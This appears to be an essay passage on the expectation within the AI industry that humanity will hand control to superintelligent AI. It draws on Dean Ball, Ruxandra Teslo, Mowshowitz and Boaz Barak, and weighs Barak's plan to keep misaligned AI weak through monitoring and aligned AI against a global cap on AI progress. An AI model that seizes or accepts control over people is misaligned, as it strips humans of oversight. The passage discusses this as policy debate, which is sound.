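Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover more than they want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". Ball said in a lecture that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). A published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), gives Ball's own views rather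 than OpenAI's.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a leading AI company told her rule by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He had come to judge the future by whether people survived, and said this outcome would still be much better than everyone dying.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no real alternative to a handover. He thinks every plan that avoids one is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that people can stay in control by using monitoring and aligned AI to keep misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world, but he thinks this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz points out that Barak's approach would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

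A group with a decisive advantage could impose such a cap on the whole world. It would also have to keep to the cap itself, even though its AI could provide longer lives, greater wealth and protection from its enemies.
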